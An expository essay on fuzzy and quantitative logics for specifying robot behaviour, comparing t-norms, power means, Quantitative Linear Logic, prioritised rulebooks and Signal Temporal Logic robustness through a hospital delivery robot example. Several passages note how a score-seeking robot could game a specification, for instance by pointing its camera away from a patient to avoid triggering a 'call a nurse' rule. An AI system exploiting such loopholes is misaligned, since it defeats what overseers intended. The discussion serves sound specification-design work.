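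Under any t-norm, a run's score for "x and y" is at most the lower of the scores x and y, because raising either score to 1 cannot lower the result and makes it equal to the other score. The minimum is therefore the largest t-norm. Klement, Mesiar and Pap (2004) identify the drastic product as the smallest. It is 0 unless at least one part is fully satisfied.

The choice of connective for "and" matters more as a specification grows. Suppose a robot meets ten requirements to degree 0.9 each. The minimum is still 0.9, but the product is 0.35 and the Łukasiewicz result is 0. A manager who accepts any run above 0.7 would pass the robot under the minimum and reject it under the other two, although it nearly meets every requirement. The required degree should therefore be set for a particular connective and number of requirements.

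### "Or" and "not"

Suppose the robot must deliver promptly or warn the ward in good time, and on one run it does each to degree 0.5. The maximum gives the run 0.5, and the product logic's "or" gives 0.75. The Łukasiewicz "or" gives 1, so meeting each requirement halfway counts as complete success. That might suit a requirement where contributions add up, such as supplying water from either of two tanks, but it seems wrong for a late delivery with a late warning.

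The versions of "not" that belong to the minimum and the product both give "not prompt" a value of 0 unless the delivery's promptness is exactly 0. A delivery that takes 14 minutes and 54 seconds is prompt only to degree 0.01, yet "not prompt" is still completely false for it. Many engineers therefore use 1 − x for "not" alongside the minimum and maximum, as Goguen originally did.

That combination also has a drawback, because formulas that are equivalent in Boolean logic can get different degrees. In Boolean logic, "the delivery was prompt" is equivalent to "the delivery was prompt and the corridor was busy, or the delivery was prompt and the corridor was not busy". If Run A has promptness 0.8 and the corridor was busy to degree 0.4, the short version has degree 0.8, but the long version has degree max(min(0.8, 0.4), min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. An engineer who splits a requirement into cases to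 make it clearer can therefore lower the robot's score without noticing.

### Conditional requirements

The table shows the degree to which the rule "if a person is near, the robot should move slowly" holds in three situations.

| Person is near | Robot is slow | Minimum logic | Product logic | Łukasiewicz logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.6 |

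In Łukasiewicz logic, a conditional whose condition barely holds is nearly satisfied even if its consequence does not hold at all. The robot in the top row has not slowed down and still gets 0.9. For a single rule this is sensible, since somebody at the edge of "near" hardly needs the robot to slow down. It becomes a loophole when the specification sets a minimum degree. If every rule must reach 0.8, the robot can ignore any rule whose condition holds to degree 0.2 or less.

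The other two logics close that loophole but bring back the sudden jumps that degrees were meant to remove. A robot at full speed satisfies the rule completely when the person's nearness is 0, but not at all when nearness is 0.001. In minimum logic, if nearness is 0.1, the score also jumps from just under 0.1 to 1 when the robot's slowness reaches 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Łukasiewicz logic is the only t-norm logic in which all the connectives are continuous.

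All three logics treat a conditional as fully true when its second part is at least as true as its first. As with promptness and comfort, this makes sense only if the two scales are comparable. If the designer's "slow" curve gives high values to fairly fast speeds, the robot can satisfy the rule while moving fast enough to frighten people.

A system can also satisfy a conditional by making its condition false. This is true in Boolean logic as well, but in Łukasiewicz logic making the condition less true also helps, and lowering its truth value by 0.1 is worth as much as raising the consequence's by 0.1. This is harmless for the speed rule, since moving away from people is a fine alternative to slowing down. But a robot can satisfy the rule "if a patient looks distressed, call a nurse" by pointing its camera away from the patient. The specification therefore also needs to require that the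 robot look at the patients.

### Averages

Many people would say that a run with one weak part and one excellent part was better than a run with the same weak part twice. Averages allow for this. The power mean of two degrees is

Mₚ(x, y) = ((xᵖ + yᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

The power mean of x and y is the ordinary mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean, the square root of xy, as p approaches 0. It approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as p rises towards infinity. So p controls how far a strong part can compensate for a weak one.

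| "And" | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.533 | 0.545 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.566 | 0.548 | A |
| Ordinary mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.30 | A |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |

The rows differ only in the meaning of "and", so choosing that meaning is part of stating the intent. An engineer who accepts a software library's default makes that choice for the ward staff. The staff can help make it without knowing what a power mean is, by saying which of the two runs they prefer. Run A scores higher than Run B when p is above about −0.58, so a preference for B rules out every power mean above that value, provided the membership functions are right.

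The ordinary mean is not strictly an "and". A run that scores 1 for promptness and 0 for comfort gets 0.5, although the compound would be false in Boolean logic. In a power mean with p at 0 or below, a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Fulfillment Priority Logic, a language for ranking requirements, also builds on power means.

### Three properties worth wanting

An "and" is idempotent if "a and a" always has the same degree as a, so repeating a requirement changes nothing. Requirements get repeated in long specifications. For example, one team might write "keep a comfortable distance" in the safety chapter and another might write it again in the patient care chapter. Under the product, which is not idempotent, this repetition lowers Run A from 0.32 to 0.128 and Run B from 0.30 to 0.18, so Run B now ranks above Run A.

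The minimum is the only t-norm that is idempotent, meaning that "a and a" always equals a. If "and" is idempotent and a is at most b, then a = (a and a) ≤ (a and b) ≤ (a and 1) = a, so "a and b" is always the smaller of the two.

Power means are also idempotent, since the average of 0.4 and 0.4 is 0.4, but repeating a requirement in a longer list can still change the result. The ordinary mean of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 is 0.53, while that of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.57, so the duplicated distance requirement puts Run B ahead here too. The repetition would be harmless if the software first combined the two copies with each other, but nothing guarantees that it will.

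Associativity means that grouping does not matter. Suppose the robot should also be quiet, and Run A was quiet to degree 0.6. If an engineer averages promptness with distance and then averages the result with quietness, Run A gets 0.60. If the engineer averages distance with quietness first, it gets 0.65, because whichever requirement stands alone has half the weight. Averaging all three at once avoids the problem, but it returns if somebody moves two of them into a sub-clause. With an associative "and", different teams can write separate chapters and combine the results in any order.

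Shadow-lifting means, roughly, that improving any one part improves the whole. The minimum lacks this property. If Run A had taken 5 minutes instead of 7, its promptness would have risen from 0.8 to 1. The product would have risen from 0.32 to 0.40, but the minimum would have stayed at 0.4, the degree for distance. This may not matter to a person comparing two runs, but a program that improves behaviour through small changes would get no sign from the minimum that the faster delivery was an improvement.

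### Why no "and" has all three

Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced the term shadow-lifting in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), where they wanted a score that would help robots learn. They observed that an idempotent "and" with shadow-lifting cannot be associative. Later papers, including the one by Capucci and colleagues, describe this as a no-go result, although in the original it is a remark with a single example.

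The example uses two lists of scores, (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. If repetition and grouping make no difference, both lists reduce to (1, 1 + ε) and must receive the same score. But the second list has a higher middle score and is otherwise identical, so an "and" whose result rises with every improvement should score it higher.

A general proof is short if shadow-lifting means that the result strictly increases whenever either part does. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use this stronger definition. Write ∧ for "and", and suppose it has all three properties. Associativity and idempotence give

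a ∧ (a ∧ b) = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ b

The two ends of this line are a ∧ (a ∧ b) and a ∧ b. Because ∧ strictly increases in its second part, different second parts would give different results, so a ∧ b = b. Similarly, (a ∧ b) ∧ b = a ∧ (b ∧ b) = a ∧ b, and because ∧ also strictly increases in its first part, a ∧ b = a. So a and b must be equal, and no such "and" exists for two different values.

Varnai and Dimarogonas themselves require a positive slope only at points where all the parts are equal and not zero. The conflict remains if the "and" is also commutative and smooth at those points. When a and b start out equal, raising both by a small amount ε must raise the result by ε, because of idempotence, and each part must contribute half of that, because their order doesn't matter. Raising only b by ε therefore raises a ∧ b by ε/2, whereas a ∧ (a ∧ b) rises by ε/4. But the equation above requires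 the two to be equal.

The local definition also permits odd behaviour away from those points. Varnai and Dimarogonas use signed scores, which are positive when the robot meets a requirement and negative when it violates one. They list six properties that a good "and" should have, among them idempotence, shadow-lifting, a sign that correctly shows whether all the requirements are met, and a result that scales with its parts. They show that the score from any "and" with all six properties must sometimes fall when one of its parts improves.

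Their own "and" can give a lower combined score when the robot does better on one requirement. Suppose the robot violates one requirement with a score of −1 and just meets the other with a score of 0. With their parameter set to 1, the combined score is −0.83. If the robot instead meets the second requirement comfortably, with a score of 2, the combined score falls to −0.95. So "shadow-lifting", the term introduced with this formula, does not mean that improving on one requirement always raises the combined score.

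Affeldt and colleagues rechecked this kind of mathematics in Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and supplied missing parts of the shadow-lifting proofs. Published connectives have errors and gaps like any other mathematics, so checking a connective this way seems worthwhile before anyone bases a safety case on it.

### Giving up idempotence

No usable "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. The minimum lacks shadow-lifting, while power means and the formula of Varnai and Dimarogonas lack associativity. The product lacks idempotence. So does the "and" of Quantitative Linear Logic, which Capucci and colleagues developed, but that logic limits the resulting problems.

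In the version that Flinkow and colleagues use, the logic works with losses instead of degrees. A loss measures how bad something is, so lower numbers are truer. Its soft "and" of two losses a and b is

(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

where log is the natural logarithm and p is a positive number called the hardness. As p grows, the result approaches the larger loss, which corresponds to the minimum of two degrees. For any finite p, it strictly increases with both a and b. It is also associative, because combining it with a third loss c simply adds e^(pc) inside the logarithm.

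If a and b are the same requirement, the formula becomes (1/p) log(2e^(pa)), which equals a + (log 2)/p. Repeating a requirement therefore adds the same penalty however large the original loss was. Flinkow and colleagues set the hardness p to 5 in their main experiments, which makes the penalty about 0.14.

If we convert a degree x to the loss −log x, the formula for the soft "and", translated back into degrees, is (x⁻ᵖ + y⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p). This is a power mean with exponent −p but without the division by 2. Omitting the division makes the formula associative, but it loses the power mean's idempotence.

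| "And" | Repeating a single requirement | Grouping | Improving one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | No effect | No effect | Helps only if that part is the lowest |
| Product | Lowers a partial degree | No effect | Helps unless another part is 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | Lowers a partial degree | No effect | Helps only if the new result is above 0 |
| Power mean with finite p | No effect | Can change the result | Helps if all parts are above 0 |
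| Varnai and Dimarogonas | No effect | Can change the result | Helps near equal parts, can hurt elsewhere |
| Soft "and" of Quantitative Linear Logic | Adds (log 2)/p to the loss | No effect | Always helps |

The small penalty matters near the boundary between pass and fail. Quantitative Linear Logic allows negative losses for requirements that a system meets by a margin, and a loss of 0 or less counts as a pass. If two requirements each have a loss of −0.05, the robot meets both, but with p = 5 the soft "and" gives about 0.09, a fail. The soft "and" can wrongly fail a system but never wrongly pass one, because it always exceeds the larger loss, by at most (log 2)/p. The soft "or" can wrongly pass a system. If two alternatives each have a loss of 0.05, the robot has achieved neither, but the soft "or" gives about −0.09, a pass. For a safety requirement with several alternatives, a specifier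 should therefore check each alternative separately.

### Two kinds of "and"

Whether repetition should count seems to depend on what is repeated. If the robot crowds two patients, most people would say this is worse than crowding one, even if both encounters were equally uncomfortable. But if two chapters of a specification mention the same encounter, it should be counted only once.

Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the late 1980s, has a separate "and" for each purpose. It treats statements as resources that a proof can't freely copy or discard. Its linear "and" joins independent statements, and its non-linear "and" joins statements that share a context. Quantitative Linear Logic uses plain addition of losses as the linear "and" and the soft formula as the non-linear one. Two encounters with a loss of 0.9 each then add up to 1.8, whereas two mentions of one encounter give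 0.9 plus the small penalty. (Capucci and colleagues follow Girard's terminology, in which the soft version is "additive" and the sum is "multiplicative". Flinkow and colleagues avoid these words for fear of confusion.)

Mainstream fuzzy logic has a similar pair of "and" operators. Logicians usually include a non-idempotent t-norm alongside the minimum, reasoning that using a partly true assumption twice may weaken a conclusion more than using it once.

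The two kinds of "and" can rank behaviour differently within the same logic. With −log x as the loss, Run A has losses of 0.22 and 0.92, and Run B has losses of 0.69 and 0.51. The sum is 1.14 for A and 1.20 for B, so A is better. The soft "and" with p = 1 gives 1.32 for A and 1.30 for B, so B is better. The specifier has to decide for each "and" whether its parts are separate matters or aspects of one matter. This is more work than using one connective throughout, but the ward staff could answer the question.

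In Quantitative Linear Logic, the loss of "if a then b" is the loss of b minus the loss of a, and it has no lower limit. Suppose a rule says that if a person is near, the robot is slow. Nobody is near, so "a person is near" has a loss of 3. The robot is moving rather fast, so "the robot is slow" has a loss of 1. The rule then has a loss of −2. If a linear "and" joins this rule to another requirement with a loss of 2, the total is 0 and the specification passes even though the other requirement is violated. The soft "and" prevents this, because with p = 5 it leaves the loss at almost exactly 2.

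Requirements about "every patient" raise the problem of repetition on a larger scale. With p = 5, a soft "and" over 20 patients who all receive the same treatment adds (log 20)/5, or 0.60, to the loss. For 40 patients it adds 0.74. The robot's loss would therefore be higher on a fuller ward even if it treated everyone the same way as before. Capucci's earlier paper *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (2024) instead uses means as quantifiers, with the harmonic mean for "every" and the ordinary mean for "some". Means divide by the number of cases, so a larger number of patients no longer raises the loss by itself.

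The harmonic mean works well for "every", since one patient with a degree of 0 brings the overall degree to 0. The ordinary mean does not suit "some" well. If the robot must find at least one nurse, and one of the 20 people on the ward is a nurse, the requirement gets only 0.05. A power mean with a large p would come closer to what the specifier meant.

### Which "and" people use

A formula can have every desirable mathematical property and still differ from what people mean by "and". Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno tested this in *On the suitability of minimum and product operators for the intersection of fuzzy sets* (1979). According to Zimmermann's *Fuzzy Set Theory and Its Applications* (2001), they asked 60 students in Aachen to rate how far each of 20 things, including a bathtub, a car and a sledgehammer, was a metallic object, a container and a metallic container. The students gave their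 ratings in two sessions about three days apart so that they would not just remember their earlier answers.

The researchers then predicted the ratings for "metallic container" from the other two.

| | Students' rating | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 0.674 | 0.552 | 0.444 |
| Car | 0.493 | 0.437 | 0.219 |
| Water bottle | 0.714 | 0.546 | 0.525 |
| Pram | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.127 |

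On average, the minimum was too low by 0.052 and the product by 0.134. Both differences were statistically significant, so the researchers rejected both formulas. The students rated 15 of the 20 things higher than the minimum. No t-norm can exceed the minimum, so no other t-norm could have done better on those 15.

The experiment is weaker evidence about requirements than about categories. "Metallic container" is a single word in German, *Metallbehälter*, and people may picture a typical one without assembling it from the two parts. Whether any formula could compute such a compound from its parts is a separate question. A nurse who asks for a prompt delivery and a comfortable distance is listing two wishes, which seems closer to what a connective does.

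Zimmermann and Zysno came nearer to that situation in later work. They suspected that people let a strong point partly make up for a weak one, so in 1980 they tested several formulas that allow this. They avoided the words "and" and "or" in their instructions, because they thought people might combine judgements in ways that neither word describes. The best formula was one they called the γ-operator. Without weights, it is

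(xy)^(1−γ) × (x + y − xy)^γ

The parameter γ sets the amount of compensation. Setting it to 0 gives the product, and setting it to 1 gives the product logic's "or". With γ = 0.5, Run A scores 0.53 and Run B scores 0.49.

They then applied the idea to bank lending. With 18 credit clerks, they drew up a hierarchy of criteria for creditworthiness, such as security and business behaviour. They also prepared 50 fictitious applications for a loan of 8,000 Deutschmarks. They compared the clerks' ratings on the higher-level criteria with predictions from the lower-level ones. The γ-operator again fitted best, while a weighted geometric mean predicted security from the applicants' property very badly.

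That success is limited evidence for the formula, because the researchers estimated γ from the same ratings that the formula was supposed to explain, and they used different values at different points in the hierarchy. A formula with an adjustable parameter at every step should fit better than the minimum, which has none. Zimmermann acknowledges that determining γ independently would have required another study. The clerks also disagreed about whom to lend to. The number of approvals per application ranged from 0 to 45, with every level of support in between.

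Still, the experiments all show that people allow some compensation, which rules out the t-norms as a general account of how people combine judgements, but they don't identify a replacement. Zimmermann doubted that one operator would suit every situation and hoped at most for "a very small number of operators to model many situations" (quoted in Douven 2021, *Fuzzy Concept Combination*).

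## Priorities and requirements that must not be traded away

Suppose a third run, Run C, delivers the medicine in 5 minutes but passes 0.6 metres from a patient. It is prompt to degree 1 and comfortable to degree 0.1, so its ordinary mean is 0.55, the same as Run B's. The five minutes saved make up for passing half a metre closer to the patient. Giving comfort more weight reduces the distance that saved time can offset, but doesn't stop the trade. Even if comfort has 80 per cent of the weight, saving five minutes still offsets passing 12.5 centimetres closer.

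An average can also understate the worst violation. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car scores −100 on a driving rule it violates and 0.1 on another it barely satisfies. The mean is about −50, which makes the violation look half as bad as it was.

Under the minimum, Run C scores only 0.1, so its speed no longer makes up for the lost comfort. However, the score now depends only on the worst-met requirement. The minimum also treats both requirements alike, although the staff may care much more about comfort than speed.

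### Fulfillment Priority Logic

*Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) proposes a language for the cases between these extremes, designed for robots that learn by trial and error. A formula in this language uses four operations to combine fulfilment values, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how far the robot meets each objective.

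| Operation | Value |
|---|---|
| x and y | Mₚ(x, y), the power mean, with p at most 0 |
| not x | 1 − x |
| x or y | 1 − Mₚ(1 − x, 1 − y) |
| x with priority offset δ | (x + max(δ, 0))/(1 + δ) |

With p at or below 0, a single 0 still makes the whole "and" 0. The "or" is defined from the "and" by duality, so "x or y" fails to the extent that x and y both fail. It equals 1 if either part does. A robot that scores 0.5 on delivering promptly and 0.5 on warning the ward gets 0.5 for the "or", whereas the Łukasiewicz "or" gave it 1.

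The offset makes a requirement less urgent. With δ = 0.5, a value of 0 becomes 0.33 and a value of 1 stays at 1. If the staff apply this offset to promptness and use the geometric mean (p = 0), Run B scores higher than Run A, 0.63 to 0.59. Without the offset, Run A scores higher, 0.57 to 0.55.

Speed can still make up for lost comfort, though it takes a larger gain in speed to do so. For example, a five-minute delivery that passes at 0.92 metres scores 0.65 and beats Run B. This is therefore much weaker than strict lexicographic ordering, in which a less important objective matters only when the more important ones are tied, although El Mabsout and colleagues call it a form of lexicographic ordering.

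The offset also removes the veto. Their specification for a simulated moon lander joins five objectives with "and", including having landed (offset 0.1) and saving fuel (offset 0.5). At p = 0, a lander with full marks on the other four objectives and 0 for having landed would score 0.62, although they write that the "and" ensures that the lander must ultimately satisfy all five. Elsewhere they square a value for emphasis, as Zadeh's "very" does. Squaring comfort also puts Run B ahead of Run A, and keeps the veto because 0 squared is still 0.

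The language permits offsets from −1 to 1, and requirements with lower offsets are supposed to take priority, but the formula does not work for negative offsets. An offset of −0.5 doubles the value, so a comfort of 0.6 becomes 1.2, and at −1 the formula divides by zero. Doubling also lowers a requirement's priority instead of raising it. With the harmonic mean (p = −1), Run B is slightly ahead of Run A, but giving comfort an offset of −0.5 puts A ahead by 0.80 to 0.71, although A was the less comfortable run. Replacing 1 + δ with 1 + |δ| would fix this and keep every value between 0 and 1. El Mabsout and colleagues' latest revision of the paper, from November 2025, has the same formula. Their own specifications use only positive offsets, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

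### How bad the worst requirement can be

A power mean with p at or below 0 still permits trades, but it limits them. Suppose n requirements have an overall value of y, and the worst of them has degree m. For negative p, any degree between 0 and 1 raised to the power p is at least 1. The definition of the power mean therefore gives

n·yᵖ = mᵖ + (the other n − 1 degrees, each raised to the power p) ≥ mᵖ + (n − 1)

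Hence mᵖ is at most n(yᵖ − 1) + 1. Taking the power 1/p, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

m ≥ (n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/p)

At p = 0 the overall value y is the geometric mean of the n degrees, so yⁿ is their product. That product can't exceed the lowest degree, m, so m is at least yⁿ. In both cases, m equals the bound when all the other requirements are fully satisfied. The table gives the lowest degree that any requirement can have.

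| "And" | 2 requirements, overall 0.5 | 2 requirements, overall 0.9 | 10 requirements, overall 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary mean, for comparison) | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| p = 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| p = −1 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| p = −2 | 0.38 | 0.825 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

El Mabsout and colleagues give the guarantee for two requirements as 0.38 when p = −2 and the overall value is 0.9. The formula gives 0.825, and 0.38 is the result for an overall value of 0.5. The latest version of the paper still has this error. It understates the guarantee, so it would not make anyone overconfident.

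The guarantee weakens as the specification grows, and it applies to a value after any offset. If promptness has an offset of 0.5, an overall value of 0.5 at p = −1 guarantees an offset value of at least 0.33, which is reached even when promptness is 0. El Mabsout and colleagues also apply their formulas to expected averages over time. An average comfort of 0.5 could mean that half of the runs are perfectly comfortable and the other half have a comfort of 0, so the bound does not protect the patient on any particular run.

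### Strict rankings

The staff might instead want comfort to always come first. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a way to specify such priorities, which they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives 0 when the car complies and a larger number for a worse violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, their example rule multiplies the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. If the rule gave only 0 or 1, a car that had to break the limit would score the same for a brief violation as for a long one.

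One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. If violation is measured as 1 minus the degree of satisfaction, Run A violates comfort by 0.6 and promptness by 0.2, while Run B violates them by 0.4 and 0.5. Run B is better if comfort ranks higher, and Run A is better if promptness does.

The writer can also leave the two rules unranked, so that neither run is better and whoever builds the planner has to choose. In the original definition of rulebooks, equal rank alone also leaves A and B incomparable. Weights come from a separate step in which the writer merges equally ranked rules into one, using a function that strictly increases with each violation. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) instead describes weighted sums as rulebooks in which all rules have equal rank.

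Strictly ranking comfort above speed means that no gain in speed can excuse any loss of comfort, which hardly anyone intends literally. Under such a ranking, a run that passes at 1.101 metres and takes an hour beats Run B, because the extra millimetre of distance counts as more comfortable. Halder and colleagues likewise object that a strict ranking places violations of 3.005 and 100 ahead of violations of 3.006 and 2.

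When the degrees are continuous, no single score can in general reproduce such a ranking. Each degree of comfort would need its own interval of scores for the degrees of promptness, and these intervals could not overlap. Only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line, but there are uncountably many degrees of comfort.

Halder and colleagues avoid both problems by sorting violations into levels. Speeding by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same level, and speeding by 10 km/h as a worse one. In their example, staying in lane has three levels of violation and making progress has six. Because there are finitely many levels, a program can combine them into a single number, with the most important rule as the first digit, and minimise that number. The result can depend on where the boundaries are. If comfort from 0.25 to 0.75 is one level, Runs A and B tie on comfort and A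 wins on promptness, but if there is a boundary at 0.5, B wins.

Strict priority can have more serious consequences than a slow delivery. Censi and colleagues tested their planner on an unavoidable collision, in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and hit at a lower speed. When a rule against collisions for which the car is at fault ranked above a rule against other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit at a higher speed. That ranking treats any collision that is the car's fault as worse than any that isn't, regardless of severity.

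A fixed order may also suit one situation but not another. The staff might rank comfort above speed for painkillers and below it for a drug that a patient needs within minutes. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, groups similar rules and changes the groups' priorities to fit the situation.

Strict rankings make long specifications easier to extend. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom never overturns an existing preference between two runs. With an average, a new requirement about noise could reverse the order of two runs. The team had about 15 rules in use and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered the order of the groups open to debate, apart from human safety at the top, and wanted public regulation to settle the parts that concern safety and liability.

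### Minimum thresholds

A minimum threshold sets the degree to which a requirement must be satisfied, and the runs that reach it can then be ranked by other criteria. If the staff demand a comfort of at least 0.5 and rank the remaining runs by their ordinary mean, Run A drops out and Run B stays. If they demand only 0.3, both stay and Run A ranks first.

The threshold protects comfort more directly than the bound on a power mean. To guarantee a comfort of 0.3 at p = −1, a manager would have to demand an overall value of 0.46, which would also reject a run with both degrees at 0.4. But the threshold also brings back a sharp cut-off. Comfort reaches 0.5 at exactly 1 metre, so the stricter threshold is equivalent to the old one-metre rule.

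*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds thresholds to a rulebook. Each rule penalises only the amount by which the risk of violating it exceeds a limit. Behaviours within the limit are equally good under that rule, so a lower-ranked rule can determine which is preferred. This removes much of the oversensitivity of a strict ranking, but it does not reward the robot for keeping more distance than the limit requires.

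The choice of limits can change which option comes out best. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement. It can keep its speed, slow gently, brake hard or move one metre out of its lane. Braking hard and moving over both rule out a collision. The chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 if the car keeps its speed and 1 in 100 if it slows gently, because some pedestrians take slowing as an invitation to cross. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second, yet each of the four options comes out best under some choice of limits.

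If a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision is acceptable, the car keeps its speed. Otherwise, it brakes hard or moves over, depending on how far it may leave its lane. A limit on the worst-case impact speed, set between about 13.2 and 15 metres per second, can make slowing gently the best option, even though that is the most likely to hit somebody. This happens because the limit applies only to the severity of a collision, not its probability. Anyone setting a threshold therefore needs to specify what it limits as well as the number.

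### A hard limit with degrees inside it

No delivery speed makes up for giving a patient someone else's medicine. A specification can check a rule against this first, reject any run that breaks it, and grade only the runs that remain. It can treat a rule against coming within half a metre of a person the same way. Runs A, B and C all satisfy the distance rule, so the grading formula ranks them. If that formula is the ordinary mean, Run C still ties with Run B. The hard limit stops the robot from trading away the last half metre, but it doesn't restrict trades made at greater distances.

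The inner formula should therefore suit the limit. Comfort has degree 0 at half a metre, so with p at or below 0 the score falls to 0 as the robot approaches the limit. With the ordinary mean, a five-minute delivery scores just above 0.5 right up to the limit and then fails outright, so a robot that seeks high scores has little reason to stay well away from the limit.

A hard limit, like any yes-or-no rule, gives no guidance when every option breaks it, for example when a crowd closes in on the robot from both sides. Censi and colleagues reject the idea of infeasible behaviour for this reason. Halder and colleagues put collisions at the top of their example ranking but give them only one level of violation, so all collisions count the same. If the car can't avoid a collision, the choice between a gentle one and a violent one depends on the next rule, which is about making progress. However,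 their design requires an outside check to approve such manoeuvres and keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve.

Grading the violation of the limit itself solves this. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring a collision by the kinetic energy it transfers to human bodies. For the hospital robot, the top rule's violation could be max(0, 0.5 − d), where d is the closest approach in metres. Every run that stays at least half a metre away scores 0 on this rule, so the graded formula below it chooses between them. If no such run exists, the robot takes the widest gap available, and only then can an extra millimetre outweigh an hour's delay.

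## Degrees for behaviour over time

A run's closest approach to a person is a single number, so Run A's 0.9 metres doesn't show whether the robot came that close for a second or followed a patient at that distance all the way to the ward. To treat those cases differently, a specification has to refer to the trace, the record of the run's states in time order. Suppose the robot logged its distance to the nearest person four times during Run A, as 2.0, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.4 metres.

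Temporal logics have three main operators for traces. "Always p" is true if p holds in every state from now on, and "eventually p" is true if p holds in at least one of them. "p until q" is true if q holds in some state and p holds in every state before it. Many also allow a time window, as in "eventually, within 10 minutes".

### Margins in metres

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) applies these operators to measured quantities. Its basic statements are comparisons such as x ≥ 0.5, where x is the distance in metres. Each formula gets a yes-or-no verdict and a robustness value, a signed number that measures the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) presents both. The usual definition of the robustness value follows, with ρ(φ, t) as the value of formula φ at time t.

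| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| always φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in the window |
| eventually φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in the window |
| φ until ψ | the maximum, over all times t′ in the window, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest value of φ before t′ |

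For "always at least 0.5 metres", the four states of Run A have margins of 1.5, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres, so the formula's value is 0.4 metres.

Calculating the value of "until" takes one more step. Suppose the robot must keep at least 0.5 metres from people until it is within 1 metre of the nurses' station. Its distances from the station were 12, 7, 3 and 0.5 metres, so the arrival margins are −11, −6, −2 and 0.5. Only the last state can give a positive result. Its value is the smallest of the arrival margin, 0.5, and the margins for distance from people on the way, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.4, which is again 0.4.

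### What the value guarantees

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved that, for values of this kind in a closely related logic, a trace with a positive value satisfies the formula and a trace with a negative value violates it. A trace with a value of exactly 0 may do either. They also proved that the verdict stays the same if every measurement changes by less than the size of the value.

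The second fact follows from the first and a short calculation. If each distance changes by at most ε, the value of each comparison changes by at most ε. Reversing a sign doesn't enlarge the change, and a minimum or maximum can't move further than the input that moved most. The value of the whole formula therefore changes by at most ε. If ε is smaller than that value, the sign can't flip. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) uses the same property of the minimum and maximum to show that small changes in a signal cause proportionately small changes in the value. If the robot's distance sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, Run A kept the half-metre limit at all four logged moments. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 metres, the distance logged as 0.9 metres might really have been 0.4.

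Fainekos and Pappas also use the robustness value to account for the time between measurements. Suppose the gap between robot and person can close by at most 2 metres per second, and the robot logs the distance every 0.3 seconds. Every moment is then within 0.15 seconds of a reading, so the true gap is at most 0.3 metres smaller than the nearest logged value. A robustness value of 0.4 exceeds that margin, so the requirement holds throughout the run. Four readings spread over seven minutes would be too far apart to show this.

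The value can understate the true margin. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always be either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal would have to move by 2 to break this rule, but each alternative has a margin of only 1, so the value is 1. The understatement comes from "or" and from operators that work like it, such as "eventually". When a trace satisfies a formula that combines comparisons using only "and" and "always", the value equals the true margin, so Run A's 0.4 metres is exact.

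### One bad moment

A robot that stayed 0.9 metres from someone in all four states would also get 0.4, because "always" counts only the worst state. Likewise, a robot that comes as close as 0.3 metres to a patient once gets −0.2, and so does one that follows a patient at 0.3 metres for the whole trip. This may be what the staff want for a collision limit, but it is hard to defend for comfort, since the patient who was followed had a much worse time.

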